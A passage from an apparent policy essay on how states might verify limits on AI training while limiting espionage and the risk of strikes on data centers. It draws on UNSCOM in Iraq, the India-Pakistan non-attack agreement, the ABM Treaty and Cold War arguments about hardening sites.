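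American technicians reportedly ran another operation without UNSCOM's knowledge. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras in Iraqi installations to its Baghdad office, and hid antennas inside it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but said everything it did was to support UNSCOM's search for weapons (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

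In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The defense analyst William Arkin studied the list of 100 targets for The Washington Post and communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He concluded that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders pilots used to attack them. Only 13 of the targets were weapons facilities, while 49 were part of Saddam's regime, including palaces, secret police offices and his guards' barracks. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, had already denied that his team had facilitated spying (RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999)).

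The choice of weapons targets is an even worse precedent for AI inspections. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, would bomb only sites that planners had identified with high certainty. UNSCOM had cameras in all the suspected missile plants on the target list and had cataloged equipment there that Iraq could not replace. According to Arkin, the planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they couldn't identify them with enough certainty. The Arms Control Association reports that Defense Secretary William Cohen gave a different reason, which was that some of those buildings also had civilian uses. If Arkin is right, Iraq lost plants it had opened to monitoring while keeping any that inspectors couldn't see.

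Iraq had already banned inspections that August, but after the bombing it rejected any future cooperation with UNSCOM, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*.

A UN panel recommended that future inspectors work for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the Iraq War, records that the panel also wanted a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies, in which the agencies would give inspectors tips and get nothing back. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, promised to follow this rule, according to the Arms Control Association. An AI inspectorate could adopt both reforms immediately. The reforms would be less useful if American and Chinese inspectors worked at each other's data centers, as they would under the MIRI draft, because it would be hard to stop them from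 telling their own governments what they had seen.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

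Daley uses this episode to argue that fear of espionage and demands for stricter verification could reinforce each other in AI. When a government shares less data because it fears espionage, opponents of the agreement in the rival country can insist on stricter verification. That requires more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear. A rival can also store the data it receives and analyze it later with better software. For example, a long series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

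Daley's remedy is "filterability", which requires that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else a monitoring system collects, and that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. UNSCOM's camera equipment would not have met these requirements. Daley admits nobody has shown that such a system would work for frontier compute against a hostile government. It also couldn't limit what spies and satellites learn by other means.

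Nuclear history suggests that states can avoid this cycle. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their more important long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete AI verification system that governments can quickly extend.

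### Using force only after proof and warning

A state could promise to attack only hidden sites or sites where inspectors had proved a violation. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as proof, and the accused state would have time to explain itself or open the site. Daley suggests responding in steps, such as extra inspections or a loss of market access.

The practical length of a warning depends on the training limit. If inspectors discovered a 145-day run on day 60, the parties could give 30 days' warning and still act well before the run finished. But a run that broke the MIRI draft's much lower limit could finish before the warning expired. The owner could also use the warning period to copy the model or move the chips, as Yandex says it did with its supercomputers.

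Iraq shows how little a rule requiring evidence before an attack restrains a powerful state. In 1998 the United States and Britain justified their bombing with an UNSCOM report on Iraq's noncompliance, but attacked before the Security Council could discuss it. In 2003 they invaded even though inspectors had regularly told the Council that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort, as a former IAEA inspector recalls in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. An evidence rule would make an unjustified attack more embarrassing, but it would give little reason for openness to a government that expected its enemy to ignore it.

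The parties would also need an amnesty, so that states that had already hidden chips would not be afraid to declare them. It might let states register hidden clusters without penalty for, say, the first 120 days of an agreement. But if states knew about the amnesty too far in advance, they could hide chips during the negotiations and decide later whether to declare them.

### Promising not to attack declared sites

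India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) traces the agreement to fears that followed Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak. Pakistan heard reports that India might bomb its uranium-enrichment plants. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed the agreement in 1988.

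The India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement covers civilian and military nuclear sites. Each country must refrain from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear facilities, and must report the latitude and longitude of its own every January 1 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988)).

The lists are of little use to a bomber. The only public ones, from 1999, give locations in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Mehmood calculates that a listed site could be anywhere within a circle 3 to 6 kilometers in radius, and the larger circle covers about 113 square kilometers. Mehmood also argues that each government may choose which sites to list. The text doesn't clearly say this, but neither government has publicly accused the other of leaving sites out.

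The pledge may have reduced the pressure to fortify nuclear sites. Before 1988, both countries hurried to build air defenses around their sites and kept them on high alert. Mehmood believes the pledge encouraged both countries to spend less and return to normal alert levels, although the evidence is thin.

As of 2024, Mehmood had found no verified attack by either country on the other's nuclear sites. The agreement faced a hard test in May 2025, when India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that were "likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to a SIPRI yearbook quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that in August 2026, India's former defense chief said an Indian munition might have accidentally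 hit Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear program. Because the current lists are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Kirana Hills was on one. The two governments still exchanged lists on January 1, 2026, for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

A similar pledge for AI could protect only declared data centers, so that declaring a site made it safer. The pledge would not have to be perfectly reliable. In the earlier example, a hidden site had a 40% chance of being destroyed, so declaring it would be safer as long as the owner believed the pledge kept the risk below 40%. But if the rival's chance of finding the hidden site fell from 50% to 10%, the owner would have to believe the risk to a declared site was below 8%. A pledge therefore works best for large clusters, which are hard to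 hide.

The India-Pakistan agreement also has gaps that would matter for AI. It includes no verification, and India rejected a clause on regular contacts because it feared Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections. The agreement also does not explicitly mention cyberattacks, and Mehmood recommends a separate ban on them. Under MAIM, states would use cyberattacks before missiles, so a pledge limited to physical strikes would leave out much of the threat.

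States may also be unwilling to promise not to attack data centers in wartime. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic centers, but Pakistan refused, partly because it relies on the threat of attacking such targets to offset India's stronger army. Large data centers are economic targets too, and some serve armed forces. The United States and China might promise to spare them in peacetime but refuse to extend that promise to a war over Taiwan.

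Imprecise coordinates would do little to protect Colossus 2, which anyone can find on a map, but they could protect smaller clusters. A state could go further and give its rivals a sealed register containing a hash for each site, computed from the address, the number of chips and a secret random number that would stop rivals from guessing the address. Inspectors would then choose some entries at random, and the state would reveal only those.

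If 30 of 1,000 entries were false, inspectors who opened 100 at random would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. If a rival's spies found a cluster by other means, its owner would have to produce a matching entry or admit that the site was undeclared. However, the protection would fade with time, because inspectors who opened 100 random entries a year would know about 41% of the addresses after five years.

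### Banning concealment from satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both barred each country from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and from deliberately concealing things in ways that impeded verification. Neither country had to admit inspectors or change its existing construction practices. Baker notes that some nuclear agreements relied entirely on satellites and, presumably, spies.

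A rule against concealment suits the largest data centers, because outsiders can already see their cooling equipment and power supply. An AI agreement could forbid owners from covering that equipment, disguising its heat or putting a false building around it. The agreement would have to define how much anti-drone netting is allowed. Following Russia's advice to make data centers less visible from the air would probably break the rule.

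A ban on concealment would help less in verifying a limit on AI training than it did with missiles. Satellites can count silos but can't see what chips are computing, and small clusters are hard to spot even when they aren't disguised. The ban would still make some ambiguous behavior easier to judge. If a state covered its cooling towers, rivals could ask it to uncover them without first proving that it was training a forbidden model.

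### Keeping data centers out of bunkers and off bases

Barnett and Scher suggest a ban on data centers in bunkers or submarines only as an example in a list of research questions. They don't say how deep a bunker would have to be for the ban to apply or what would happen to existing ones. They also ask for a "palatable and viable version of 'putting bombs under each other's data centers'", which shows how much vulnerability they think a stable standoff might need.

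The ABM Treaty is a partial precedent for a bunker ban, because it limited defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Inspectors could detect many violations of a ban early, since digging is visible from space. But a ban would be a lot to ask of the UAE, for example, which wants to protect its data centers from Iranian missiles whether or not it has any dispute with the United States or China. A rule against only secret bunkers might be more acceptable. It would allow a state to build underground if it gave notice before digging and let inspectors check the construction against the plans.

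Locating data centers away from military bases would protect them from attacks meant for other targets and keep inspectors away from military secrets. According to The Week, the Indian munition that may have hit Kirana Hills was apparently seeking radars near Sargodha. *Why Kirana Hills Matters* (Khan, 2026) cites the site's closeness to Mushaf air base as one reason it is strategically sensitive.

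Governments are moving in the other direction; the U.S. Army, for example, plans to have data centers on its land. A total ban is therefore unlikely, but states could keep the largest training clusters off bases and put military computing in separate, smaller buildings. Those buildings would have to be small enough, or open enough to inspectors, that they couldn't be used for a forbidden training run.

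### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Some proposed equipment would let inspectors check whether a data center was following the rules while revealing little else. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching secure processors to AI chips. These processors could compare snapshots of a chip's memory with the job the owner declared and report whether the two matched, without showing inspectors the model or its training data.

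This would ease worries about espionage but do little about air strikes, because hiding a model's design from inspectors doesn't hide the building it is in. To reduce the risk of attack, the equipment would also have to limit what it reveals about locations, as the method of timing a chip's replies does. A state might fear even an accurate report if its rival could treat one bad result as grounds for an immediate strike.

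The antennas in UNSCOM's equipment give states a good reason to distrust devices that another government has built. As a safeguard, inspectors can bring ten identical devices and let the host pick one at random to install, then take the other nine apart. If all ten contained a hidden antenna, the host would have nine chances to find one. If only one did, the host would have a 90% chance of finding it, provided its engineers could recognize it. A flaw hidden in a computer chip could be much harder to spot than an antenna.

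Daley cites research that measured and reduced the information leaked by six narrow verification tasks. This is a useful start, but a full system would use many such tasks, and an adversary could combine their results with satellite images and intercepted messages. Baker expects some chip owners to object to any foreign inspectors or equipment near their secrets, but points out that states accepted such access in nuclear arms control.

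### Should states be allowed to harden their data centers?

Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter argued that nuclear weapons are safer for everyone if they can survive an attack. A country whose missiles are vulnerable may feel it has to use them before it loses them. If enough of its missiles would survive, it can wait, and its enemy gains less by striking first. This argument seems to contradict proposals to keep data centers vulnerable, including MAIM's advice against hardening them.

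Suppose a government values its main cluster at 100. It thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is about to attack the cluster, and that an attack would have an 80% chance of success. Its expected loss is 40. If striking first would prevent the attack but bring other losses of 30, the government would have a reason to strike. If hardening the cluster cut the attack's chance of success to 40%, the expected loss would fall to 20, and the government would do better to wait.

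The analogy with missiles is imperfect, however, because a first strike on a rival's data centers would leave its missiles intact and so might not prevent an attack. The pressure to strike first in AI would come more from fear of falling permanently behind than from fear of attack. Hardening data centers could ease that fear, since a country that expected its own cluster to survive a strike would have less reason to destroy its rival's.

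Cold War governments protected their missiles, but under the ABM Treaty they left most of their cities without missile defenses so that both sides would fear retaliation. People who want to ban the hardening of data centers treat them like the cities, as valuable things a state should fear losing, while people who want data centers to survive an attack treat them more like the missiles. The missile comparison would be stronger if armed forces came to depend on AI running in data centers to defend themselves.

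Hardening an AI facility can make an attack more likely while construction is under way. A rival that expects the site to become invulnerable next year may decide to attack it this year. A finished bunker may discourage attacks, but it also makes it harder to use force against a state that breaks a limit on training. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, which relies on being able to disable AI hardware as a last resort.

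Hardening sites openly could still make inspections more acceptable. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of finding an undeclared site and attacks half the capable sites it knows about. The table shows the owner's expected loss if the site is worth 100.

| Type of site | Expected loss if undeclared | Expected loss if declared | Cost of declaring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 80% of attacks succeed | 20 | 40 | 20 |
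| Hardened: 20% of attacks succeed | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Hardened, but inspections reveal weak points: success rises to 40% | 5 | 20 | 15 |

Hardening removes three-quarters of the disadvantage of openness, but most of this benefit disappears if inspectors learn where the air shafts and power cables are and tell the attacker. Inspectors could avoid this by following fixed routes and leaving structural drawings at the site. But to be sure there were no hidden rooms, they would have to see the structure during construction, when they could learn about its weak points. UN employees who could not take drawings away might be more acceptable than officials of a rival government.

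Fordow shows that a hardened site can stay open to inspectors for years, but not that hardening made Iran willing to admit them.

A reasonable compromise would let states openly protect data centers against drones and smaller missiles, require notice of any underground construction, and ban concealment of either kind of site. States with dangerous neighbors could then defend their data centers, and inspectors and satellites could still find them. People who think only the threat of destruction would stop a race to superintelligence would find this too permissive.

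### What could work between the United States and China?

| Remedy | Between the United States and China | Toward a much weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Force only after agreed proof and warning | Weak, because each could block a finding against itself | Usable, but a strong state may ignore the evidence |
| Pledge not to attack declared sites | Promising in peacetime, because either could retaliate | Weak unless another power guarantees it |
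| Ban on concealment from satellites | Promising for large sites | Workable, though a state without good satellites could not check in return |
| Ban on bunkers | Unlikely; advance notice is more realistic | Easier to impose, but leaves the state exposed to its neighbors |
| Separation from military bases | Possible for the largest clusters | A chip supplier could require it |
| Equipment that preserves secrets | Most useful here, if both countries help to build it | A supplier could install it, but the owner may distrust it |
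| Open hardening | Could make inspections easier to accept | Could do the same, but weakens threats of force |

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking a much larger war. That risk makes a threat to enforce a limit by force less believable and a promise not to attack more believable. Both countries also have satellites good enough to check large sites for themselves. A ban on concealment and a pledge not to attack declared sites in peacetime would therefore be a sensible place to start. These measures wouldn't verify a limit on training, but they could make it safer to let inspectors in later.

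Even these steps require both governments to want an agreement. Daley argues that they might exchange warnings about large training runs if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that thought it could gain a lasting advantage by reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to warn its rival, even with better inspection equipment.

Strong countries can threaten weaker ones more credibly, but can't reassure them as easily. Iraq let inspectors back in, and when the United States invaded anyway, Iraq could not punish it. A small country with a declared data center would be in a similar position. A pledge from several powers might help, particularly if one of them had troops in the country or a large investment in the data center. A weaker state might still decide that its own weapon was its best protection.

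Chip suppliers have an alternative to threatening force. The UAE depends on the United States for advanced AI chips, so the United States could make inspections a condition of future sales. If the UAE refused, the United States could withhold the next shipment instead of bombing the UAE's existing data centers. This would work less well against China, which makes its own chips and can buy smuggled ones. A supplier would also have less leverage once a country had all the chips it wanted, so it would need to write inspection rights into the contract before delivery.
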